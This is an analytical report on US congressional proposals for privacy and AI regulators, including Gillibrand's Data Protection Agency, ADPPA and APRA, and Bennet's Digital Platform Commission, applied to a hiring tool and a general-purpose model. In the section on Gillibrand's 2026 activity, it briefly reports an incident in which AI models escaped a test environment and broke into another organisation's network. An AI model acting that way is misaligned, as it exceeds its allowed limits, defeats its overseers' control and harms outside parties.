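# Kirsten Gillibrand's Data Protection Agency and the debate in Congress over a federal AI regulator

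## Gillibrand's Data Protection Agency

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, proposed creating a federal Data Protection Agency in bills introduced in 2020, 2021 and 2024. The agency would have overseen how companies and public bodies handle personal data. The 2021 and 2024 bills expressly included automated decision systems, which are software, including AI, that makes decisions or helps people make them. None of the three bills got out of committee. Other members of Congress have instead proposed leaving privacy to an existing regulator, setting up a commission for large digital platforms, or licensing AI models.

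### What the FTC already does

The United States has no general privacy regulator. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does most of this work by policing unfair and deceptive business practices across much of the economy. A company that breaks the promises in its own privacy policy has deceived its customers. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit to them or to competition. The FTC also enforces narrower statutes on particular kinds of data, such as credit reports and information about children online. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Instead, it obtains an order, typically by settlement, and can seek penalties if the company later breaks that order. Facebook's $5 billion settlement of July 2019 came about this way.

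Gillibrand thought the FTC had done too little with the powers it had. Her office's *Confronting A Data Privacy Crisis, Gillibrand Announces Landmark Legislation* (2020) accused the FTC of failing to enforce its own orders and failing to act on dozens of detailed privacy complaints. The release also described the United States as the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, without a data protection agency. A president cannot create one by decree, because only Congress can give a new agency the power to write binding rules for private companies and fine them.

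Two cases help show what such an agency could do. In the first, a firm uses software to score its 60,000 job applicants a year and interviews those with high scores. In the second, a company is about to release a general-purpose AI model that its customers can use for anything from drafting letters to writing software.

### Three bills

Gillibrand introduced the *Data Protection Act of 2020* in the U.S. Senate on February 13 of that year. It had no cosponsor when Biometric Update covered it in *Senator proposes new digital privacy agency with sweeping powers*. Cathy Cosgrove pointed out in *A run down of US Sen. Gillibrand's proposed Data Protection Act* that, unlike other senators' privacy bills, it would create an enforcement agency and leave specific privacy rights and duties for later.

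This first version was the most demanding in its treatment of new high-risk data practices. The agency's functions included holding a formal public rulemaking before anyone could start such a practice, and "reviewing and approving new high-risk techniques or applications". That comes close to licensing, which requires a company to get government permission before it develops or releases a product. But the bill didn't provide for an application, a deadline or a test for approval. Gillibrand dropped both functions from the later versions.

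In June 2021, Gillibrand introduced a new version of her bill, the *Data Protection Act of 2021* (S. 2134), with Sherrod Brown of Ohio as cosponsor. Brown, who then chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wanted an agency "like the CFPB", the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. Gillibrand's office listed the additions to the bill in *Gillibrand Introduces New And Improved Consumer Watchdog Agency To Give Americans Control* (2021). They included reviews of mergers involving large holders of data, an office of civil rights and triple penalties for violations against children.

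Some of the 2021 bill's less advertised changes matter more than the publicized ones. The 2020 bill would have required the agency to use the FTC's test of unfairness, which weighs injury against benefit. The 2021 bill dropped that test and extended the ban to "abusive" and "discriminatory" practices. It also freed the agency from any duty to conduct cost-benefit analysis, although *Data Protection Act of 2021 (Gillibrand) Section-by-Section*, from Gillibrand's office, still described a duty to consider benefits and costs.

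Gillibrand's later bills removed the director's protection from dismissal. Under the 2020 bill, the president could remove the director only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a standard formula for independent agencies, which Congress keeps at some distance from the president's direct control. The same words protected the CFPB's director until June 2020, when the Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Seila Law v. CFPB*. The Court held that Congress may not shield the sole head of an agency with such broad executive power from the president. The ruling left the bureau in place but allowed the president to dismiss its director for any reason. Gillibrand's 2021 and 2024 bills kept a single director but let the president remove the director "at will". She could instead have chosen a commission with several members, a structure the ruling did not affect.

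Gillibrand introduced the *Data Protection Act of 2024*, S. 5170, on September 25, 2024, without a cosponsor. The bill largely repeats the 2021 text, but it widens the definition of an automated decision system from a process that "makes a decision, or facilitates human decision making" to one that "automates, analyzes, aids, or augments decisions". It also adds carbon emissions to the subjects of risk assessments and provides for publishing the assessments where the law allows.

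All three bills went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and none made it out of committee. LegiScan's *US SB3300* (2020) records that the first died there. AGORA's entry on the *Data Protection Act of 2024* (2024) lists the last as defunct. Bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends, and the 2024 version had just over three months before then, so it had little chance of passing.

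### How the 2024 agency would have worked

The 2024 bill applies to any "data aggregator", which is nearly anyone who collects, uses or shares more than a trivial amount of personal data in commerce. It expressly exempts only individuals who do so for purely non-commercial reasons. Government bodies are covered too, because the bill defines "person" to include them. The bill also counts inferring data as collecting it, so a company that deduces from a customer's shopping that she is pregnant has collected that fact.

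The bill requires extra oversight of any "high-risk data practice", defined as one that fits at least one of eleven entries. These include any use of an automated decision system, and any decision about a person's access to a product, service or opportunity that is based "to any extent" on such a system. Other entries cover large-scale profiling, systematic processing of publicly accessible data, identification by face or fingerprint, precise location, and scoring people for jobs, credit, insurance or housing.

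The bill describes two studies for these practices. A risk assessment, done before deployment, sets out the system's design, purpose and training data, weighs its costs against its benefits, estimates the risk of inaccurate or discriminatory results, and records what the company has decided to do about that risk. An impact evaluation, done after deployment, checks how accurate the system has been, whether it has harmed some groups more than others, and whether the promised precautions worked.

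However, a company has to carry out these studies only if the agency requires them, which the bill lists among the agency's functions. The company also does not need approval to go ahead after a bad assessment. The agency's stronger power is rulemaking, which lets it issue binding rules after public notice and comment. It must write rules that identify high-risk practices, and those rules may restrict or prevent them. The agency could therefore forbid a kind of system in advance, but it would not approve products one at a time.

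The agency would regularly supervise larger operators, defined as those with annual revenue above $25 million or with data on at least 50,000 people, households or devices a year. It could demand reports from them, examine them periodically and charge them fees, which would go into the agency's own fund at a Federal Reserve bank. Companies below both thresholds would be exempt from the examinations and fees but would still have to follow the rules.

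That money gives the agency some of its remaining independence. Its officials could also testify to Congress without clearing their testimony with the White House, and the bill does not require the agency to send its rules there for review. These protections look weak compared with the president's power to dismiss the director, which a president who disliked a rule could use instead of cutting the budget.

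The FTC would give the agency its power to write rules and guidelines under a list of existing privacy statutes, but would keep its authority over unfair and deceptive practices. The transfer would take place on "the transfer date", which the 2020 bill set at one year after enactment. The 2024 bill uses the phrase without defining it, so Congress would have had to add a definition.

The bill would preempt, or override, little state law. It would leave in place any state law that protects people better than it does, and state attorneys general could enforce the bill's provisions themselves. The bill has no clause allowing individuals to sue under it.

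### The clause on judicial deference

The 2021 and 2024 bills, unlike the first, would require courts to accept the agency's reasonable interpretation of the act where the act is silent or ambiguous and the agency has followed proper procedure. In 2021 this restated existing doctrine. Courts had generally deferred to reasonable agency readings of unclear statutes since the Supreme Court decided *Chevron* in 1984.

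The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. It held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies work, requires judges to decide for themselves what a law means. Gillibrand introduced her third bill three months later with the clause unchanged. The clause would now have made an exception to this rule for one agency.

It is uncertain whether courts would have upheld the exception. The ruling rested on an ordinary statute, which Congress can override, and the majority accepted that Congress may delegate discretion to an agency within constitutional limits. But the majority also described interpreting the law as the proper work of judges, and Justice Clarence Thomas argued separately that *Chevron* deference had violated the Constitution. The Court did not decide whether Congress may order deference outright. If courts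 struck down the clause, the agency would still have its specific instructions to write rules, which probably give it a fair amount of discretion. The clause covers only the new act, not older statutes such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act that the agency would also administer.

The clause matters for AI because the bill's central terms are open to interpretation. For example, it is unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot would "aid" a decision if a manager asked it which candidate to interview. The clause would require courts to accept the agency's answer if it was reasonable, rather than decide the question themselves.

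### The hiring tool

The 2024 bill would clearly cover the firm that scores 60,000 applicants. Its software is an automated decision system, the scores affect access to an opportunity, and the bill lists scoring for employment separately. Because the firm has data on more than 50,000 people, it would come under supervision even if its revenue were below $25 million. Buying the software from a vendor would change little, since the bill's prohibitions also apply to service providers that handle data on another company's behalf.

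The agency could require the firm to assess the tool before using it. The firm would have to describe the data behind the scores, state whether applicants can see or contest them, and estimate the risk of bias. After some months of use, it would have to test for disparate impact by checking whether the tool rejects members of a protected group more often, even if nobody intended that. The bill's list of protected classes omits age, which is surprising given its relevance to hiring. The definition of privacy harm may fill the gap because it covers adverse employment decisions.

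Suppose the tool then breaks one of the agency's rules for 30 days. Treated as a single continuing violation, the maximum penalties are these:

| The firm's state of mind | Maximum per day | Maximum for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| Reckless | $25,000 | $750,000 |
| Knowing | $1,000,000 | $30 million |

The agency or the court must consider the firm's resources, its good faith and the gravity of the harm, so the actual penalty could be far lower. The bottom tier is insignificant for a large employer. Even the top tier is small compared with the FTC's $5 billion Facebook settlement. At $1 million a day, a single violation would take more than 13 years to reach that amount.

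Companies may fear the other remedies more. The agency could order the firm to stop, and the firm might have to give up any revenue, data or algorithm "attributable to a violation". A firm that had built its recruitment around the tool would then lose both the tool and the money spent training it. The 2020 bill provided for giving up unjust gains but did not mention algorithms.

### A new general-purpose model

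The law would also cover the developer of a new general-purpose model, but for a different reason. Developers commonly train such models on text and images from the web, which contain a lot of personal data. That makes the developer a data aggregator, and "systematic processing of publicly accessible data on a large scale" is a high-risk practice however the model is later used. Customers who use the model to rank tenants or grade loan applications would involve it in other listed high-risk practices. The agency could therefore demand an assessment before release, including an account of the training data, and could act if the model exposed private facts or produced discriminatory decisions.

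The agency could also act against some kinds of AI misuse. The bill defines "privacy harm" broadly to include financial loss, physical injury, fear and covert manipulation, and it covers harm to society as a whole. For example, a fraudster who clones a grandson's voice to steal a pensioner's savings is using personal data to cause a privacy harm.

But the definition covers only harm that results, at least in part, from the collection, processing or sharing of personal data. A model that helps a user design a pathogen, or finds an unknown flaw in a power grid's software, can do enormous damage without processing anyone's personal data. The risk assessment is similarly limited. It covers accuracy, bias, discrimination and privacy harm, but does not require testing what a model can do or whether it stays within its instructions.

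The bill barely addresses the dangers specific to the capabilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The agency could seek to take a whole model away from a developer that trained it on unlawfully gathered personal data. But if the same model had been trained lawfully, the agency would have no clear ground for delaying its release, even if the developer's own tests showed that it could run a cyberattack unaided. A determined director might try to use the entry on "new technologies", but that also depends on privacy harm.

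### Breadth and overlap

Biometric Update called the agency's powers "sweeping" in 2020, and the later bills are broader in some ways. They cover computational processes that aid decisions, which include a spreadsheet that ranks sales leads. A website reaches the supervision threshold if it logs about 137 new devices a day. If so much is high-risk, the label no longer helps the agency decide where to look, and small businesses may face duties written with Facebook in mind.

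Gillibrand's bill partly addresses this by allowing the agency to limit a rule to a subcategory of data aggregators. Her office also promised model standards that would make compliance easier, especially for small businesses. Both depend on the agency's choices. It could regulate narrowly or very broadly, depending on how cautious or ambitious its director was, and companies could not tell from the statute which to expect.

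The other obvious difficulty is overlap with the FTC. Both bodies could pursue the same company for the same unfair use of data, the agency under the new act and the FTC under its existing one. A hiring case might also involve the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination. The bill requires the agency to coordinate with these bodies but does not specify which body goes first.

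Gillibrand replies that the FTC has had its chance. Ed Mierzwinski of the consumer group U.S. PIRG, whose endorsement appears in her 2020 release, said that consumers need a tough, independent cop and that "The FTC is not that agency." This is a reasonable case for a specialist, but it is not a reason for the FTC to keep a parallel power over the same conduct. The evidence is also one-sided, since it comes from Gillibrand and her allies, and in the Facebook settlement that her office cites, the FTC was enforcing one of its own orders. The FTC's record could instead support giving it more money and stronger powers, which is the approach of bills such as the American Data Privacy and Protection Act.

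### Gillibrand's later record on AI

In February 2024, before the third bill, Gillibrand linked the agency to AI in an op-ed for *The Hill*. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted her in *Op-ed* (2024) as saying that the agency's data protection rules would help fight phishing and other scams, "including those utilizing artificial intelligence". This fits the bill's scope, since such scams rely on personal data.

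Gillibrand has since turned to military AI. On June 2, 2026, she introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which her office described in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use* (2026). The bill would ban using AI to select nuclear targets or launch nuclear weapons, and would restrict autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Senior defence officials would have to approve other "high-consequence" uses in writing. Companies supplying frontier models would have 72 hours to report a security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and seven days to report concerning behaviour by the model. The Defense Department would oversee all of these rules. According to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, no other lawmaker had joined the bill, and Gillibrand planned to offer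 parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill.

In July 2026 Gillibrand returned to the subject of scams when she and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wrote to the heads of nine AI companies about the safety of chatbot companions for older and vulnerable users, as her office reported in *Gillibrand Cracks Down On AI Scams Against Seniors* (2026). The senators asked what testing the companies do and how they track harm, including hospitalizations and deaths.

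Gillibrand came closest to addressing the regulation of frontier models in August 2026, when she and four other Democratic senators wrote to the Trump administration about its handling of new models. Their letter cited a June order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide for more than two weeks. It also cited an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another organisation's network, a danger that the Data Protection Agency would have had little power to address in advance. In her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Gillibrand called for a "transparent, durable, and standardized regulatory AI framework", developed with Congress.

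She did not name a body to run it. She appears not to have reintroduced the agency bill in 2025 or 2026, and none of her office's three announcements from the summer of 2026 mentions the Data Protection Agency. The announcements also don't show her endorsing or opposing a separate AI regulator or a licensing scheme.

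## Privacy bills that rely on the Federal Trade Commission

The main alternative to Gillibrand's agency is to write privacy rights into law and have the FTC enforce them. The most successful bill of this kind was the *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (ADPPA, H.R. 8152). Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it in the House in June 2022 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from Washington State. Unlike Gillibrand's bills, it got through committee, but the full House never voted on it.

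### What ADPPA would have required

American privacy law mostly lets a company do what its privacy policy discloses. ADPPA would have limited data collection itself. A company could collect, use or pass on personal data only as far as was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide something the person had asked for, or to serve one of 17 listed purposes, such as billing, preventing fraud or targeted advertising. A map app could therefore track its users' location, but a flashlight app could not. A company could handle sensitive data, such as health records and private messages, only when strictly necessary, and could not collect it for advertising. The bill would also have let people see, correct and delete their data.

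The bill would have given the FTC a year to set up a Bureau of Privacy similar in size to its bureaus for consumer protection and competition. It treated any violation as a breach of an FTC rule, so the FTC could have sought penalties even for a first offence if the company had acted knowingly. The maximum in 2022 was about $46,500 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A knowing violation lasting 30 days would have cost a company up to $1.4 million, compared with $30 million under Gillibrand's bill, although the FTC could ask for more by counting each affected person as a separate violation.

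State attorneys general could also enforce the act. Starting two years after it took effect, individuals could sue for compensation under some of its provisions, but not under its basic limit on collecting data. Companies could also hold most adult customers to arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

### ADPPA beside Gillibrand's bill

Gillibrand's 2024 Senate bill leaves most duties to later rulemaking. It requires the Data Protection Agency to write rules that let people see, correct and delete their data and that limit what companies collect, but it sets neither the limits nor a deadline. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) itself contained limits, which would have taken effect 180 days after enactment. The FTC could have added to them by rulemaking only on particular subjects, such as new types of sensitive data. It could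 have issued only nonbinding guidance on the central question of what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate."

Under ADPPA, companies and customers would have known most of their duties and rights from the start, but Congress would have had to amend the act to fix any problems. The Data Protection Agency could change its rules more easily, but a new director could also undo them. Congress could combine the two approaches by enacting duties like ADPPA's and giving the agency the power to enforce and extend them.

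The bills conflict more directly over state law. ADPPA would have stopped states from keeping or passing any law "covered by the provisions of this Act", apart from 19 listed exceptions, including civil rights laws, employee privacy laws and the Illinois law on biometric data. Gillibrand's bill lets every stronger state law stand. If the federal rule gave companies 45 days to delete a person's data, California could require deletion within ten days under Gillibrand's bill, but probably not under ADPPA.

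ADPPA required two kinds of study of algorithms:

- **Yearly impact assessments.** A "large data holder" had to assess any algorithm that posed a "consequential risk of harm", describing its training data and outputs and the steps taken against discrimination. To count as large, a company needed annual revenue of at least $250 million, data on more than 5 million people or devices, and sensitive data on more than 200,000.
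- **Design evaluations before deployment.** A company of any size that knowingly developed an algorithm to process personal data for a "consequential decision" had to evaluate its design and training data first.

ADPPA would have required companies to assess their algorithms without being asked, whereas Gillibrand's bill requires assessments only if the agency requests them. Companies would have had to send each assessment to the FTC within 30 days, but would not have had to publish it or a summary. The FTC could not have blocked a system because of a poor assessment, though it could have sued over a system that used personal data to discriminate. Gillibrand's agency could restrict a class of systems by rule. ADPPA also did not define "consequential", so companies would have had to rely on FTC guidance to tell which algorithms they had to assess.

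### The hiring tool and the general-purpose model

ADPPA would probably not have covered the firm that scores 60,000 applicants. The bill's definition of personal data excludes information that an employer collects from job applicants and uses solely for hiring. Its rules on algorithms apply only to systems that process data the bill covers, so they would not apply to a tool that used only this applicant information. The trade publication TechTarget nevertheless listed bias in hiring among the harms the bill addressed, and the bill does name employment among the subjects of an impact assessment.

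The exclusion has limits. A software vendor would probably lose it by reusing applicants' answers to improve its product for other clients, and a job site that ranks candidates for many employers is not a prospective employer. Employers still welcomed the exclusion. The HR Policy Association's *House Panel Passes Data Privacy Bill* (2022) noted that the group, which represents large employers, had long argued for it. It also noted that ADPPA would not have overridden state laws on employees' privacy, so applicants would have kept whatever protection their state gave them.

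Much of ADPPA also would not have applied to the developer of a new general-purpose model, because the bill excludes information from any website open to the public, including one that charges a fee or requires a login. The developer could have trained the model on public web pages without having to justify it under ADPPA. Gillibrand's bill, by contrast, treats large-scale processing of public data as a high-risk data practice.

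Customers' conversations with the model are personal data that the developer collects itself. ADPPA would have let the developer use them to improve the same product, but not to build an unrelated one. Mixing them with web pages might also have brought the web pages under the act, because public information would have lost its exclusion once a company combined it with covered data. A court would have had to decide whether putting both in one training set counted as combining them.

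The design evaluation requirement would probably not have covered the model either, because its developer does not design it for a particular consequential decision. A bank that built a loan-screening product on the model would have had to evaluate that product. ADPPA would not have given the FTC the power to delay a release on the grounds that the model could help with a cyberattack, and Gillibrand's bill would not have given her proposed agency that power either.

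### Why ADPPA stalled

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 on July 20, 2022. Pepper's *House Committee Advances Bipartisan Federal Data Privacy Bill to Full Chamber* identifies the two opponents as California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, and reports that several California members feared the bill would weaken their state's privacy law. To address this concern, the bill would have let California's privacy agency enforce the federal act. But the agency would have enforced Congress's rules in place of many of the state's own, and California could not have strengthened them later.

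Nancy Pelosi, another Californian, was then Speaker of the House and decided which bills came to a vote. That September, she said ADPPA did not guarantee the same protections as California law, and she never scheduled a vote on it.

In the Senate, ADPPA needed the support of Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee. She thought its enforcement was too weak, and objected to the wait before individuals could sue and to companies' use of forced arbitration. The House committee had cut the wait from four years to two, but this did not satisfy her. Her complaints were reasonable, since individuals could sue over few of the bill's provisions. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

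The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, turned the American Data Privacy and Protection Act into a model state bill and recommended it to Maryland's legislature in testimony in February 2023 (EPIC, 2023). Maryland passed a privacy law the following year with a limit on data collection similar to the model bill's.

### The American Privacy Rights Act

Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired the House committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act in April 2024. It again relied on the FTC, which could widen the definition of sensitive data by rule, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The draft also addressed some of Cantwell's objections to ADPPA. *The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), a summary of the June version, says companies could not force people into arbitration over substantial privacy harms.

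The April draft of APRA kept ADPPA's definition of an algorithm and its civil rights protections, according to the IAPP's *How APRA could affect AI*. In May, the National Law Review reported, a revised draft changed the trigger for an impact assessment from a "consequential risk of harm" to a "consequential decision". The June version dropped the civil rights and algorithm provisions.

Removing them was meant to win Republican votes, but it led civil rights groups to withdraw their support, and House Republican leaders still objected to letting individuals sue. The committee abruptly cancelled its meeting to consider the bill, as Feiner reported in *A meeting to consider a bipartisan privacy bill just crumbled*. The idea of testing algorithms moved to separate bills, such as Representative Yvette Clarke's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), which would require evaluations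 before deployment and impact assessments afterwards.

### The privacy bills of 2026

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, introduced the *Online Privacy Act of 2026*, H.R. 8014, on March 19, 2026. It is the current bill most similar to Gillibrand's plan, and it shows how her approach could be combined with ADPPA's. The bill sets out rights and duties in the statute itself, including a right to human review of automated decisions, and would create a Digital Privacy Agency to enforce them. Individuals and states could also sue.

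For the hiring tool, the right to human review could matter more than an assessment, because a rejected applicant could use that right herself. Lofgren's definition of personal information covers job applicants' data but excludes public information, unless someone made it public unlawfully. Most web pages used to train a general-purpose model would therefore fall outside the definition. Lofgren introduced the bill without a cosponsor, and it went to three House committees.

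The other main bills of 2026 do not follow Gillibrand's approach. The *Consumer Data Privacy and Security Act of 2026*, S. 4211, was introduced in the Senate on March 25. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, introduced bills with the same title in 2020 and 2021 that left enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. The new bill probably does the same, since it cites the sections of federal law that ADPPA used to give the FTC its powers. It does not appear to have advanced since its introduction.

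The leading House bill is the SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413. Republicans Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, and John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced it on April 22, according to the National Law Review's *One Nation, One Privacy Law* (2026). The bill would require data brokers, which trade in personal data, to register with the FTC, which would run a public registry of them, PYMNTS reported. The bill draws on existing state privacy laws, so it probably leaves general enforcement to existing authorities.

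ADPPA had sponsors from both parties, but Democrats did not help write this bill. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*, Pallone said Republicans had "lost the plot". Brookings' *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy* (2026) called the draft's preemption of state law broad and its departure from the earlier bipartisan bills significant. At a subcommittee hearing on June 3, members split along party lines over the loss of state protections, StateScoop reported. That hearing appears to be the bill's latest formal step. All three bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

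### Strengthening the FTC or replacing it

The FTC has brought privacy cases since the 1990s and has investigators and lawyers who know the subject. It could have started enforcing ADPPA as soon as the act took effect, whereas a new agency first needs a director, staff and offices. The CFPB, the model for Gillibrand's agency, opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010 and had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. The FTC's head start matters less for algorithms, because ADPPA would have given companies two years to begin studying theirs.

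The HR Policy Association, which represents employers, made a related argument in *Senate Privacy Reform Bill Covers HR Data*. It questioned the need for Gillibrand's bill because other agencies already enforce federal law in some of the same areas. The group has a stake in the debate because her bill covers personnel data, which ADPPA mostly does not cover.

The FTC's critics point to its small privacy staff. In 2019 the agency told Congress that about 40 of its employees worked full-time on privacy and data security. Britain's data protection regulator had about 500 staff, for a population a fifth the size of the United States'.

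The FTC's power to write rules is limited. Under a 1975 law, it must show that an unfair practice is widespread and offer a hearing before it can issue a general rule against the practice. Most agencies need only publish a proposal and consider public comments. The FTC began work on a rule about commercial surveillance in August 2022 and still had not proposed one when the administration changed in January 2025.

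Congress could fix the FTC's weaknesses in funding and rulemaking without creating an agency, but ADPPA would have done so only in part. It authorized "such sums as may be necessary" for the FTC but left the funding to later budgets, while Gillibrand's agency could charge companies fees. The bill also allowed faster rulemaking only on listed subjects. If a new use of AI had caused harm that the bill did not cover, the FTC would have had to use the slower procedure or ask Congress for another law. Gillibrand's approach to rulemaking is better suited to a fast-changing technology.

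Gillibrand's agency would not clearly be more independent than the FTC, since the president could dismiss its director at will. The law protects FTC commissioners from being dismissed without cause, but President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats in March 2025 anyway.

A new agency would also face the political objections that have kept Congress from strengthening the FTC. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in 2024 that he could not support a privacy bill that gave "unprecedented power to the FTC", according to *American privacy rights act house lawmakers legislative hearing*. He is unlikely to prefer a new regulator with broader powers.

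## Bennet's Digital Platform Commission and the 2023 AI Insight Forums

Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, also proposed a new regulator, but he defined its jurisdiction by type of company instead of type of data. On May 12, 2022, he introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act, which would have created a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission to oversee social networks, online marketplaces and similar services. Peter Welch of Vermont introduced a nearly identical bill in the House. The advocacy group Public Knowledge traces the idea to a 2019 book by Harold Feld, its senior vice president.

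On May 18, 2023, Bennet and Welch, who had since moved to the Senate, introduced a revised version, the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (S. 1671). Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate hearing that he supported a new agency for AI. Bennet called his plan "an FCC for digital platforms" in a speech his office published as *On Senate Floor, Bennet Makes the Case for a New Federal Body* (2023). The Federal Communications Commission regulates broadcasting and telephone networks. Bennet argued that Congress does not approve drugs or write airline safety rules itself, so it could hardly expect to regulate a technology moving as fast as AI.

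### How the commission would have worked

The 2023 bill covers any "digital platform", which it defines as an online service that acts as an intermediary between users, and between users and sellers. It exempts news organizations, small platforms, and companies whose online sales are a trivial part of their business. The Small Business Administration would have had 180 days to define which platforms count as small.

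Gillibrand's bill applies to the use of personal data, so the two regulators would have overseen different companies. Her Data Protection Agency, but not Bennet's commission, would cover a local lender that scores loan applicants with software. A video site that promoted dangerous stunts to every visitor without using personal data would mostly be the commission's concern.

The commission would have had extra powers over "systemically important" platforms. A platform would have qualified if it was open to the public, had significant user engagement, did business mainly across state or national borders, and had significant nationwide economic, social or political effects. The commission would have defined those effects by rulemaking. It could have considered a platform's market power, its daily users, its influence on the spread of news, and the harm to people it shuts out.

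Once three commissioners were in place, they would have had 180 days to decide whether to write special rules for these platforms. Those rules could have covered moving data between services, auditing algorithms, and publishing regular assessments of how harmful content spreads. The commission could also have written rules for ordinary platforms, adjusted to their size and dominance.

The bill would have created a Code Council to draft technical standards and codes of conduct. Its 18 members would be divided equally among platform representatives, people from public interest groups and universities, and technical experts. The council would take between 180 and 360 days to vote on a proposal. The commission would then collect public comments for 45 to 90 days before adopting, changing or rejecting it, and would have to explain its choice. A code would therefore take more than seven months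 at the fastest, although the commission could bypass the council and write a rule directly.

The commission could demand information from any platform, order it to stop a violation, and make it compensate victims. It would set the fines for knowing violations, up to a yearly total of 15 percent of the platform's global revenue, or $15 billion for a company with revenue of $100 billion. A single knowing violation of Gillibrand's 2024 bill that lasted all year would cost at most $365 million. Bennet's bill also lets individuals sue, which hers does not.

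The commission's funding would have been less secure than that of Gillibrand's agency, which could have charged companies fees. Bennet's bill authorized $100 million for the first year, rising to $500 million by 2027, but Congress would have had to appropriate the money each year.

### What the 2023 bill added on AI

Bennet's office published summaries of both versions of the bill, the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* and the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary*. Comparing them shows how much of the AI language was new in 2023.

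| Provision | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Algorithmic process" | Determines how information is presented to users | Also makes a decision or generates content |
| "Digital platform" | Intermediary between users, or between users and sellers | Goods and services now include content "primarily generated by algorithmic processes" |
| Possible rules for systemically important platforms | Fair, transparent and unbiased algorithms | Also auditing, accountability and explainability |
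| Public risk assessments | Spread of harmful content | Expressly include harms from algorithms |
| Code Council | Standards in general | Expressly includes transparency and accountability of algorithms |

The new version also added a finding that generative AI threatened to magnify the harms of digital platforms. It required the commission to write a design code for services used by children and to start work on age verification. Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023) described the proposed commission as a regulator for AI providers as well as platforms. The sponsors intended roughly that, but the bill's text does not fully achieve it.

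### The hiring tool and the general-purpose model

The firm that scores 60,000 job applicants would probably fall outside the bill, because it uses the software to choose its own staff and does not act as an intermediary. A job site that ranks candidates for thousands of employers would count as a platform, and the commission could require audits of its rankings if it were systemically important.

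The one exception would be if the firm with 60,000 applicants were a large online marketplace. The commission was to ensure that "the algorithmic processes of digital platforms" are fair, and since 2023 these have included processes that make decisions, so it could argue that the firm's hiring tool was one of them. It could not make that argument about a supermarket chain using the same software.

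It is less clear whether the bill covers general-purpose models. A public chatbot offers content generated by an algorithm, which the sponsors wanted to cover. But the bill defines a platform as a service that facilitates interactions between users "and" between users and sellers, and someone asking a chatbot for help with a letter is not interacting with another user. The summary from Bennet's office uses "or" instead, so the "and" may be a drafting error, but a court would start with the bill's text.

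A chatbot would have even more trouble meeting the test for systemic importance, which requires significant engagement among users, such as through groups and shared posts. A service with hundreds of millions of users might never qualify if each of them talked only to the model. The commission would then have to rely on its general rulemaking power.

That power still suits the dangers of frontier models better than Gillibrand's bill or ADPPA does, because the commission's purposes include making algorithms "safe". The commission could plausibly have required a public chatbot to pass tests of whether it helps with cyberattacks, even if no personal data was involved. It could also have issued an order against a company it believed "will violate" the act. But Bennet's bill doesn't provide for approving models before release, and a model that a company is still testing, or uses only internally,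 is probably not part of a platform.

### Five commissioners and one president

Bennet proposed a five-member commission instead of the single director Gillibrand chose. The president would appoint the commissioners to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to one party. A director can act faster, but a commission needs a majority for each rule and its minority members can object in public, which makes sudden changes of policy less likely.

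Commissions also used to have a legal advantage. The Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Seila Law* left Congress free to protect the members of some commissions from dismissal. The Court took most of that freedom away on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It ruled 6–3 that the law protecting FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause was unconstitutional, siding with President Trump over his dismissal of the FTC's Democrats and overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the protection.

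The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. An agency exercises that power when it writes binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them for the government. Bennet's commission would have done all three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress likely can no longer protect members of such commissions from removal without cause. The Court upheld that protection for Federal Reserve governors on the same day, but relied on the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new technology regulator could not claim.

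Bennet's bill has no clause limiting the dismissal of commissioners. The statutes that created his two models, the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), have none either, but lawyers had long assumed that members of both had some protection from dismissal. The ABA Journal reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named both agencies among those whose structure the ruling would upset.

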